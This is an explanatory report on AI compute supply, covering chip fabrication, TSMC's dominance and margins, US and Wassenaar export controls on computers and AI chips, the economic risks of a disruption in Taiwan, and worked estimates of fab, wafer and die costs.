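# Dual-use chips: how foundry economics and export controls decide who gets AI compute

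## Chips as dual-use goods, and the chain from design to training run

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic these models use, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The processing capacity of these chips is called compute. A few companies can design a competitive accelerator, fewer can supply the memory and manufacturing equipment needed to make one, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates most of them. Armed forces can use the same chips as banks and search engines, so the United States requires licences to export the best ones, especially to China. How much compute a company or country can get therefore depends on both chip production and export rules.

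### From design to training run

A chip starts at a fabless company, which designs and sells chips but owns no factory. Nvidia is the largest in AI. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software and simulate them. The result is a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. The design then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. TSMC is the main one, and SMIC is the leading foundry in China.

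The foundry's factory, or fab, works on wafers, thin polished discs sawn from a rod of very pure silicon. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on government and the chip industry, describes a cycle that fabs still follow in outline. The fab grows a layer of insulating oxide on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive material, the resist. Light shines through the mask onto the resist, a developer washes away the exposed parts, and etching removes the oxide beneath them. The fab then adds boron or phosphorus atoms to the bare silicon to change how it conducts. It repeats the cycle for further layers and adds metal wiring on top. Today's fabs print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the coarser patterns.

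Each generation of this process is called a node and has a name in nanometres, such as 3 nm, though the number no longer measures any particular feature. The important measure is how densely the process packs transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for one of TSMC's 3 nm processes and 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production. A single piece of logic can measure at most about 850 square millimetres, so in theory it could hold about 190 billion transistors at TSMC's density and about half that at SMIC's.

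When the wafer is finished, a saw cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. Some don't work. The share that do is the yield, and it falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. (In the 1980s, by Slomovic's account, about 10 percent was typical for the most complex chips.)

A logic die alone is of little use for AI because it would spend most of its time waiting for data. It needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the logic. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all of it. Logic and memory sit together on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections, and joining them is called advanced packaging. TSMC also does much of this work, under the name CoWoS. Epoch AI describes Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator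 as two large logic dies joined with eight stacks of HBM. People in the industry call the whole package a "chip", but they often call a bare die a "chip" too, so a production figure may refer to either.

Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro mount the packages on boards and add ordinary processors, networking, power and cooling. One common Nvidia system connects 72 accelerators in a rack so they can exchange data almost as if they were one machine. The racks go into data centres. Many of these belong to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). An AI developer either owns a cluster of these racks or rents one.

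Training a model means showing it batches of examples and adjusting its internal numbers slightly after each batch. The developer splits the work across groups of accelerators, which process their shares and exchange results before the next step. According to Epoch AI, training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, takes tens of thousands of accelerators. 50,000 accelerators would fill about 700 of the 72-accelerator racks. As clusters grow to that scale, communication takes up more of the time, and the chips sit idle for part of it. A chip count therefore overstates the compute a developer gets, especially where the networking or software is poor.

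### What export law means by dual-use

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The bureau's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil uses as well as uses in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction.

Whether an item needs an export licence depends on its technical parameters, its destination, who will use it and for what. The dual-use label is not enough to settle the question, because the same regulations also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones that the stricter arms-export rules leave out. An exporter who shows that a chip was used for a weather model therefore hasn't shown that it needed no licence.

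Computers are among the clearest examples of dual-use goods. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, lists weapons design, battlefield modelling and the simulation of nuclear explosions among the military uses of machines that also forecast weather. It also notes that engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that a useful simulation of a nuclear test needs secret data from real tests, which few countries have. A fast computer therefore helps a weapons programme that already has the other ingredients. People disagree about whether that is reason enough to restrict AI chips.

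### The government as first customer

Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon, had hardly any civilian buyers at first. Jack Kilby demonstrated one at Texas Instruments in 1958, without government money, and Robert Noyce at Fairchild found a way to manufacture them. Private customers were sceptical, and IBM, then the largest private customer of every major chipmaker, left integrated circuits out of its new 360 series of computers.

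According to Slomovic, two government decisions changed this. In 1962 NASA, the civilian space agency, chose integrated circuits for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both wanted reliability, since every separate part and soldered joint could fail. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes how Texas Instruments built two equivalent computers for the Air Force as a demonstration, one from 9,000 separate components and the other from 587 integrated circuits.

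Slomovic gives the sales that followed, in millions of dollars (the federal figures up to 1964 are estimates, and the column for other buyers is a subtraction):

| Year | Total shipments | To the federal government | To other buyers | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
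| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Government purchases grew almost thirtyfold in these years, but the government's share fell because other buyers' purchases grew even faster. Across all types of semiconductors, the federal share fell from 48 percent in 1960 to 12 percent in 1977.

These federal purchases were not strictly military, since they include those by NASA, the CIA and the agencies for atomic energy and aviation. Apollo's share of the total is unclear. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats a documentary's claim that NASA alone was buying 60 percent of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the whole government's share was 72 percent in 1965 and 53 percent in 1966, unless the documentary counted chips rather than dollars.

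The government mattered more as a buyer than as a sponsor of inventions. Slomovic quotes an MIT study which found that almost none of the major innovations in semiconductors came directly out of defence-sponsored projects. Government agencies paid high prices for the first units and ordered in volume. Because chip costs fall steeply as manufacturers gain experience, these purchases brought prices down for later customers.

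Chipmakers then had good reasons to prefer commercial customers. A military chip had to survive wider ranges of temperature and radiation and pass a special reliability programme. The supplier also had to keep making it for the lifetime of a weapon, long after commercial buyers had moved on. By 1979 the Defense Department was worried enough about falling behind to start a programme for very fast chips, which began at about $200 million and was approaching $1 billion by 1988. The chips worked, but they were expensive and weapons managers didn't want to risk untried parts, so by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving them. Intel had refused to take part and was about to unveil a commercial processor with over a million transistors.

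The programme also led to an early version of today's dispute over export controls. The Department restricted commercial use of the results because it feared the Soviet Union would copy them, and the contractors complained that Japanese rivals would take the civilian market in the meantime.

Government purchases are now "a very small part of total production", according to *Trusted Microelectronics Critical Defense*, and commercial demand drives the industry. A customer of that size can't pay for a leading-edge fab or decide what it makes. An army that wants the best chips has to buy them from production lines, many of them in Taiwan, that phone makers and cloud companies paid for. A government that wants to keep such chips from a foreign army therefore has to restrict a civilian product, and most of the buyers it turns away will be civilians.

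### Thresholds that had to keep moving

Western governments have restricted computers on this reasoning for decades. From 1949 the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, kept a common list of goods that its members would not sell freely to the Soviet bloc, and it could block a member's export. The United States and Japan added an agreement on supercomputers in 1984. By the early 1990s the American rule measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and defined a supercomputer as one that reached 195. *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS, raised the threshold to 1,500. Ten years later, McLoughlin and Fergusson report, most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

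The licensing threshold had to rise as computers got faster. In August 2000, sales to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence for computers rated above 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) raised the general control level to 190,000, nearly a thousand times the 1992 figure, although the rules behind the two numbers differ in detail. *Export Controls* (2000), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that builders had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine, and called the control system ineffective for that reason. The same objection applies to AI, because exporters ship individual chips and servers, but models are trained on clusters of them.

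CoCom dissolved in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. The arrangement is voluntary, and its members make their own licensing decisions and cannot block one another's sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought the members' new measure of computer performance into American law. The formula counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, and gives most ordinary processors a weight of 0.3. The limit started at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. After several increases, the bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it from 29 to 70, which the members expected to leave room for "a few years' growth".

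The Wassenaar formula's 64-bit rule made sense for nuclear simulation, but it misses most of what an AI accelerator does. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 can perform up to 13.5 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and the formula counts none of them. American rules on AI chips use a different measure that includes operations on shorter numbers.

Agreeing on a better one through Wassenaar is also difficult. Additions to its lists need consensus among its 42 members, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that one of them, Russia, has vetoed several. The EU and a growing number of states have responded by adopting their own controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists neither China nor Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its fabs, as a member.

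### The chain to follow

How much AI compute someone can get depends on the output of each step in a chain. Fabs process wafers, the good dies from those wafers become accelerators, accelerators fill clusters, and clusters carry out training runs. Export rules can restrict any of these steps. They can keep lithography machines out of a fab, stop a foundry from processing wafers for a particular customer, or require a licence for an accelerator or the HBM inside it. They can also limit what a data centre abroad may install, or who may rent it remotely to train a model.

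A restriction has an effect only where it creates a shortage or worsens an existing one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is currently shortest of HBM, so extra logic dies alone would add little to its output. The effect of a rule on any buyer therefore depends on which link in the chain limits that buyer and how far the rule would move that limit.

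## Measuring how far chip fabrication depends on TSMC

TSMC can make chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google at the same time because none of the three owns a fab and TSMC doesn't sell chips of its own. Before the 1980s, almost all chip companies made the chips they designed, and designers had to know the quirks of their own company's production line.

### How design separated from manufacture

Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto set out to make that knowledge unnecessary. Their textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), reduced a fab's requirements to a short list of rules for the minimum width and spacing of lines. They wrote the rules in multiples of a single length, lambda, so a metal wire might have to be at least three lambda wide. Designers could follow the rules without knowing any of the chemistry, and the fab didn't need to know what a chip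 was for in order to print it. When the process improved, the same design could be printed smaller by reducing lambda.

Conway's group tried this in 1979. It collected designs from about a dozen universities, and Hewlett-Packard fabricated them together on shared wafers, so the designs shared the cost of the masks. Two years later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding a permanent service of this kind.

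Early fabless firms such as Xilinx, which started in 1984, had to buy spare capacity from chipmakers with products of their own. These suppliers could see their customers' designs and could take the capacity back whenever their own sales picked up. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987 as a pure-play foundry, one that sells no chips of its own. The Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips put up most of the money.

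After that, starting a chip company took engineers and design software but no factory. Nvidia's founders started theirs this way in 1993. OpenAI has now taken the same approach with its first AI chip, Jalapeño, which it designed with Broadcom and which TSMC makes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

### Why one foundry got most of the business

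In *The Global Microchip Conflict*, Harit and Budania (2026) trace Taiwan's dominance to the widening gap between the costs of designing and fabricating a chip. Most of the fabrication cost is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that developing a process and equipping the fabs costs $10 billion, and that each wafer then costs $5,000 to make. A foundry that makes a million wafers over the life of the process has an average cost of $15,000 per wafer. One that makes 250,000 has an average cost of $45,000 and can't match its rival's price without losing money. A company that makes only its own designs needs very high sales to fill a fab, but a foundry can combine orders from many customers.

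Engineers also learn more about where defects come from with every wafer they process, so the foundry that processes the most wafers tends to raise its yield fastest. Its customers then get more working dies per wafer, which attracts more customers and brings in more wafers to process.

Customers also have reason to trust TSMC with their plans, because it has no products of its own that compete with theirs. Samsung once made the processors for Apple's iPhones while selling competing phones, and from 2011 the two companies were suing each other over the phones' designs. Apple began moving its processors to TSMC in 2014.

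A second foundry would give large customers bargaining power, and some have tried to keep one in business, but it is expensive. The simple lambda rules once let designers ignore the fab, but they stopped working as features shrank. Each foundry now gives its customers a thick, confidential set of rules for its own process, so moving a chip to another foundry means redoing much of the physical design.

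### How the field shrank

In the early 2000s, about two dozen companies made logic chips at the leading node, 130 nm. Most dropped out when the next process cost more than their sales could support. Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would stop developing its own leading processes after 45 nm. AMD put its fabs into a new company, GlobalFoundries, in 2009. Fujitsu, Renesas and Toshiba turned to outside foundries for their newest logic around the same time. In 2014, IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its fabs.

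GlobalFoundries itself gave up in August 2018. It had a 7 nm process well under way but too few customers to fill a fab of economic size, and AMD, its former parent, moved its 7 nm chips to TSMC. UMC, Taiwan's other big foundry, had also decided to stay with older nodes. That left TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and Intel was years late with its own next process. (SMIC has since reached roughly 7 nm with older machines.)

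No company has left this list since 2018, so counting companies doesn't show that TSMC's lead has kept growing. Market shares do, though they depend heavily on which market is measured.

### Which share to use

Revenue is the easiest thing to measure. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, ranks foundries by revenue every quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took in about $40.2 billion, or 72.5 percent of the market, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent, SMIC 5.4 percent and UMC 3.9 percent. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) describes this as the pure-play market, but the ranking includes Samsung, which also sells many chips of its own.

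Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. TSMC contributes 5,256 points, and the next three companies together add 79. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its total is above 1,800.

Revenue share has two weaknesses as a measure of dependence on TSMC. It rises when TSMC raises its prices, even if TSMC makes no more wafers. It also lumps the most advanced processors together with cheap power-control chips, which many foundries can make.

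Shares of leading-node output avoid the second problem, but definitions of "leading" vary. One widely quoted figure gives TSMC 92 percent of logic chips at 10 nm or finer. The Japanese bank MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) gives Taiwan as a whole only "over 60%" of production below 10 nm, and over 90 percent at the finest nodes. The 92 percent figure probably comes from estimates for 2019, before Intel made comparable chips in volume.

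Revenue data give a rough estimate for 2026. In the third quarter, TSMC earned 69 percent of its wafer revenue at 5 nm and finer. If the same proportion held in the second quarter, that was about $27.7 billion. Samsung's entire foundry revenue that quarter, including older nodes, was $3.26 billion. Even if all of that had come from 5 nm and finer, TSMC would have had 89 percent of the two companies' total. Reducing TSMC's proportion from 69 to 60 percent, to allow for packaging and other income, lowers the result only to 88 percent. The estimate excludes Intel, whose leading-edge wafers mostly go into its own processors and so aren't available to other designers.

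TSMC's share is higher still for AI accelerators. Lawfare, a site on national security law, says TSMC makes virtually all of the advanced chips. In Epoch AI's data on the leading AI chip designers, all the logic dies come from TSMC wafers at the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes. The main exception is Huawei, which now relies on SMIC. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in compute. Huawei's share of the world total must be smaller still, because TSMC also makes the accelerators of Google, Amazon and AMD. With a small allowance for other Chinese designers and for Samsung, TSMC's share is probably above 95 percent.

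| What is counted | TSMC's share | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| All foundry revenue | 72.5% (Q2 2026) | How much power does TSMC have over prices across the chip industry? |
| Foundry revenue at 5 nm and finer | about 90% (estimate for 2026) | Could the designer of an advanced chip go elsewhere? |
| AI accelerators, by compute | probably above 95% | How much new AI compute would be lost if TSMC stopped? |

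TSMC's share of AI accelerators is normally the right measure of how far AI compute depends on the company. Its 72.5 percent share of foundry revenue greatly understates that dependence, because other foundries earn 27.5 percent of the revenue but make perhaps a twentieth of new AI compute.

### What TSMC earns, and from whom

TSMC's results show how profitable this position is. The table's 2025 figures come from TSMC (2025), and its 2026 figures come from *台积电 2026 年第三季度净利润 7630.6 亿元新台币，同比增长 68.7%* (杨, 2026), a summary of the company's announcement. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production.

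| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.10 billion | $46.72 billion |
| Gross margin | 59.5% | 66.4% |
| Operating margin | 50.6% | 58.7% |
| Wafer revenue from 2 nm | none | 8% |
| from 3 nm | 23% | 33% |
| from 5 nm | 37% | 28% |
| from 7 nm | 14% | 10% |
| from older nodes | 26% | 21% |

In the third quarter of 2018, just after GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes, TSMC (2018) reported revenue of $8.49 billion and a gross margin of 47.4 percent. Revenue has since grown five and a half times, while the margin has risen by 19 percentage points. Companies that face strong competition seldom achieve both. Pricing is part of the reason. The heise online article *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* linked the high margin in 2025 to expected price increases.

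Learning costs also reduce TSMC's margin, which fell slightly from the previous quarter because the company was shipping more 2 nm chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). A new node usually starts with poor yields and expensive machines that have yet to pay for themselves.

The node names can mislead. TSMC counts its 4 nm processes in the 5 nm line, heise online notes, and Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators are among the chips made that way. So the fall in that line from 37 to 28 percent doesn't mean that AI chips are in retreat. In dollars the line grew slightly, from about $12 billion to $13 billion, while 3 nm doubled from about $7.6 billion to $15.4 billion. (These sums treat all revenue as wafer revenue, so they run a little high.)

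High-performance computing brought in 68 percent of TSMC's third-quarter revenue, about $31.8 billion, and smartphones brought in 21 percent, about $9.8 billion, according to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). TSMC defines high-performance computing to include ordinary PC and server processors, so AI's share is lower than 68 percent, but phones are no longer the largest source of revenue. An AI chip designer that wants more wafers is mostly competing with other AI chip designers.

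Customers headquartered in North America provided about three quarters of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and Chinese customers provided less than a tenth. These figures don't show where the compute went, because revenue is assigned by the customer's headquarters. A wafer that Nvidia orders counts as North American even if the finished accelerator ends up in Malaysia.

Nordqvist (2026) reported in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* that the company expects fourth-quarter sales of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion. TSMC plans capital spending of at least $60 billion for the year.

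### What the rivals ship

Margins like these should attract competitors, and governments are paying some companies to compete. These companies make many announcements, so what each one ships to outside customers is a safer guide to its progress.

Samsung is the only other foundry that sells leading-edge wafers to outsiders on any scale. Farooqui (2026), in *Despite uptick, Samsung foundry revenue remained far behind TSMC in Q2 2026*, reports significant new orders this year. Samsung's foundry revenue still grew by only 1.8 percent in the second quarter, and its share fell because others grew faster. Some of the new work is on base dies, the logic at the bottom of an HBM stack, so Samsung is contributing to accelerators that TSMC makes. Its best-known AI contract, signed with Tesla in 2025, is worth $16.5 billion and runs to 2033. That comes to about $2 billion a year, which TSMC now earns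 in four days.

Intel is harder to judge because it does make advanced chips in volume. It started production on its newest process, 18A, in 2025, but for its own laptop processors. Its foundry division reported over $4 billion of revenue in every quarter that year, nearly all of it for work on Intel's own products. Intel is not among the top five foundries in TrendForce's ranking for the second quarter of 2026. UMC ranked fourth with $2.18 billion, so Intel's sales to outside customers were presumably lower than that. Nvidia bought $5 billion of Intel shares in 2025 without committing to have Intel make its accelerators. Intel also sells AI chips, so other AI chip designers would have to trust a competitor with their designs.

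Rapidus, a company backed by the Japanese government, is still a development project. It showed working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027.

Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that the company would probably need its own gigantic fab, which he called the Terafab, and that it was worth talking to Intel about it. A leading-edge fab takes years to build and more time to reach good yields, so whatever comes of the talks, they will add nothing to the supply of accelerators in 2026.

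Of these, I would rank Samsung first for the next two years and Intel first after that, but neither could replace more than a small part of TSMC's output at short notice.

### What a disruption in Taiwan would do

A buyer can in principle depend on TSMC without depending on Taiwan, because TSMC has fabs abroad and has made Blackwell wafers in Arizona since October 2025. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association expects planned investments to give the United States almost 30 percent of world capacity below 10 nm by 2032. President Trump has spoken of the country having half of all chip manufacturing by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new fabs will make a meaningful difference soon enough, given shortages of labour and water and the pace of AI. A wafer fab in Arizona also does not replace Taiwanese suppliers, of which the Council counts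 150 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone.

Chip supply can be disrupted without an attack on Taiwan. In March 2026 the war in the Middle East threatened supplies of chipmaking materials and raised fears about the cost of power in Taiwan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran War Chokepoints Begin to Cast Doubt on Global Chip Supply* (2026). TSMC's record results later in the year suggest that the company coped.

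Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world output (reported in Insurance Journal, 2026). Estimates for a blockade vary more. The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its site Vision of Humanity, estimates a loss of 2.8 percent of world output, while Bloomberg's 2024 estimate was 5 percent.

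Much of the difference depends on how easily factories can do without the missing chips. The 2024 model used assumed wartime production losses of 85 percent in industries that use leading-edge logic and 62 percent in those that use older logic, such as carmaking. According to The Columbian's account of the model, the real losses could be smaller if other countries raised output or manufacturers found workarounds, and larger if Taiwan's chips proved irreplaceable. These figures are largely assumptions because nobody has seen a stoppage of this size.

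In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI's Daniel Carey estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. He traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and used them to model both a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling of the US and Chinese economies.

The tables matter because most chips reach their users inside other products. Suppose a carmaker spends 2 cents of every dollar of output on chips and 10 cents on electronic control units. If chips make up a fifth of the value of those units, the carmaker buys another 2 cents' worth of chips indirectly, so its total exposure is double its direct purchases. Repeating this calculation for the suppliers' suppliers and summing over all industries gives a country's total. China would probably score high on this measure because it has a large manufacturing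 sector and assembles much of the world's electronics.

Bloomberg's earlier figures offer a rough check. Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026) gives losses of 16.7 percent of GDP for China and 6.7 percent for the United States in the worse scenario, and of 8.9 and 3.3 percent in the milder one. China's loss as a share of GDP is therefore 2.5 times the US loss in the worse scenario and 2.7 times in the milder one. The agreement is encouraging but limited as evidence, because Bloomberg's losses also include trade barriers and financial panic. Input-output tables also value a chip at its price, so they can understate the loss when a car can't leave the factory because it lacks a $5 chip.

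The United States also depends on China for chipmaking supplies. More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, as does about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*).

The 2.7 figure gives the wrong direction for AI compute because it covers whole economies, including cars, phones and washing machines. Epoch AI's import data indicate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, installed accelerators would keep running, but American companies would lose nearly all of their new supply. Chinese companies would lose less, because export controls already keep most of TSMC's best chips from them and their domestic production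 would continue.

This bears on the idea of a "silicon shield", the hope that China won't attack an island whose chips it needs. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, raise the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine could do more to deter a war than aircraft carriers. Lawfare points out that export controls may be weakening that protection, since a country already cut off from Taiwan's best chips has less to lose. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are even considering banning firms such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries. It also argues that Beijing wants Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips. If so, chips were never as strong a deterrent as the name "silicon shield" implies, though a war would still do heavy damage to China's wider economy.

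## Working out what a fab, a wafer and a chip cost

Replacing even part of TSMC's output in Taiwan would take several new fabs, and a leading-edge fab now costs more than $20 billion. Each wafer's share of a fab's cost depends on how much of the fab's capacity is in use. An accelerator's cost depends on the cost of the wafer, the number of good dies per wafer, and the cost of memory and packaging.

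### What a fab costs

The cost of a fab doubles about every four years, according to an observation named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, puts the cost in 2015 at about $14 billion. If the doubling had continued, a fab would have cost nearly $80 billion by 2025.

The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated much lower costs. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* reports IBS estimates of about $20 billion for a 3 nm fab and $28 billion for a 2 nm fab, each processing about 50,000 wafers a month. That is a 40 percent increase between nodes that reached volume production about three years apart. At this rate the cost doubles in about six years, so it is still rising as Rock's law predicts, but more slowly.

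Costs rise because finer patterns take more work. BCG, a consulting firm, finds that each major node has historically needed 5 to 15 percent more mask layers than the one before. Each extra layer sends the wafer through the machines again, so to maintain its output, a fab needs more machines and a larger cleanroom to hold them. IBS attributes most of the cost increase at 2 nm to additional EUV machines.

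BCG estimates that owning a leading-edge fab completed in 2026 will cost $35 billion to $43 billion over ten years, including materials, power, wages and repairs. The estimate assumes that the fab uses a new generation of EUV machines at roughly $300 million each. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company doesn't plan to adopt those machines until 2030. BCG's estimate is therefore probably too high for TSMC's 2 nm fabs.

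Most of the upfront cost of a fab is equipment. The McKinsey Global Institute modelled a fab for 28 nm chips, a much older node, and found that equipment made up about 35 percent of the lifetime cost of production and construction 10 to 15 percent. Equipment is therefore 70 to 78 percent of their combined cost. At roughly 75 percent, a $28 billion fab would need $21 billion of equipment and $7 billion of construction. Equipment's share is probably higher at 2 nm, which requires EUV machines that a 28 nm fab doesn't need.

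### From the fab to the wafer

Accountants depreciate a fab, spreading its price over the years in which it earns money. For example, a fab with a five-year life that can make 30,000 wafers a month would make 1.8 million wafers at full production. If the fab cost $25 billion, the capital cost would be about $13,900 per wafer. If customers ordered only 70 percent of what it could make, it would produce 1.26 million wafers, and the capital cost would rise to about $19,800 per wafer.

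Five years is a common accounting life for chipmaking machines, but buildings last longer, and investors also want a return on their money. The result is quite sensitive to these choices:

| Fab and assumptions | Capital cost per wafer |
|---|---|
| Illustrative fab, full use | $13,900 |
| Same fab, 70% use | $19,800 |
| Same fab, full use, with a quarter of the cost (the building) spread over 20 years | $11,300 |
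| Same fab, full use, with investors earning 10% a year | $18,300 |
| IBS's 3 nm fab, full use, five years | $6,700 |
| IBS's 2 nm fab, full use, five years | $9,300 |

The IBS fabs are cheaper mainly because they make more wafers per dollar spent. The illustrative fab is closer to what a newcomer might face than to TSMC's position.

Wafer prices are confidential, and the reports conflict. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites two reports on the price of a 3 nm wafer, one of about $20,000 and the other of $25,000 to $27,000. Both reports give around $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer. Epoch AI uses a range of $17,000 to $22,000 for 3 nm, and found that this range implied somewhat more wafers than another research firm had counted, which would fit a true average price a little above $20,000.

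At $20,000 a wafer, capital costs would be 69 percent of the price if the illustrative fab ran at full capacity. At 70 percent of capacity, they would be nearly the whole price, leaving almost nothing for silicon, chemicals, power or wages. GlobalFoundries and others left the leading edge because of economics like these. At $30,000 a wafer, the fab could cover its capital costs at either level of use, though with much less to spare at 70 percent.

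TSMC does far better than this. Its gross margin was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so its production costs, including depreciation, were about a third of revenue. On a $30,000 wafer that would be about $10,000. But the margin is an average over many fabs, and the older ones contain machines that TSMC has already fully depreciated.

The effect of 2 nm production on TSMC's gross margin gives a rough idea of what a 2 nm wafer costs to make. On its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said that starting 2 nm production would lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year. If 2 nm brings in a tenth of revenue over that period (it brought in 8 percent in the third quarter), a 3.5-point drop would mean that its margin is about 35 points below that of everything else, or roughly 35 percent against 70. A $30,000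 wafer would then cost nearly $20,000 to make, about twice the company-wide figure, though the cost should fall as the process matures.

Many estimates divide a fab's cost by its rated capacity and so ignore utilisation, the share of capacity in use. The error is currently small for TSMC's leading nodes. TrendForce reported in October 2025 that TSMC's 3, 4, 5 and 7 nm lines were running at full capacity, while its older lines had spare capacity. TSMC also cited higher utilisation as one reason for its rising margin, both in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and in its guidance three months later. The error is much larger for a new foundry that has a fab but few customers.

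### From the wafer to the die

A round wafer can't hold a whole number of rectangular dies without waste at the edge. A common approximation for the number of complete dies is

N ≈ π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim.

The die in Nvidia's H100 accelerator measures 814 mm², and a standard wafer is 300 mm across. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives 70,686 / 814, or about 86.8. Subtracting the correction for partial dies at the edge, 942.5 / 40.3 or about 23.4, leaves about 63 candidate dies. The real number is slightly lower because fabs can't use the outermost few millimetres of the wafer. With the 3 mm edge that Epoch AI assumes, the formula gives 60.

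Some of these dies will have defects. If defects fall at random with an average density of D per square centimetre, a die of area A has A × D defects on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often random events occur, then gives the probability that a die has none:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The area must be in square centimetres, so 814 mm² becomes 8.14 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is exp(−0.814), or about 44 percent, and the wafer provides about 28 dies without defects. The table uses a wafer price of $17,000, Epoch AI's estimate for the process used to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

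| Defects per cm² | Yield | Perfect dies per wafer | Wafer cost per perfect die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 42 | $405 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 28 | $610 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 12 | $1,370 |

Doubling the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2 per cm² more than doubles the cost of a die, and the effect is greatest for large dies. At 0.1 defects per cm², a die of half the size, 407 mm², would have a yield of 67 percent, and a wafer would provide about 93 working dies. These would make 46 pairs, compared with 28 working large dies. Designers can therefore save silicon by splitting a processor into smaller dies, though they pay more to join them.

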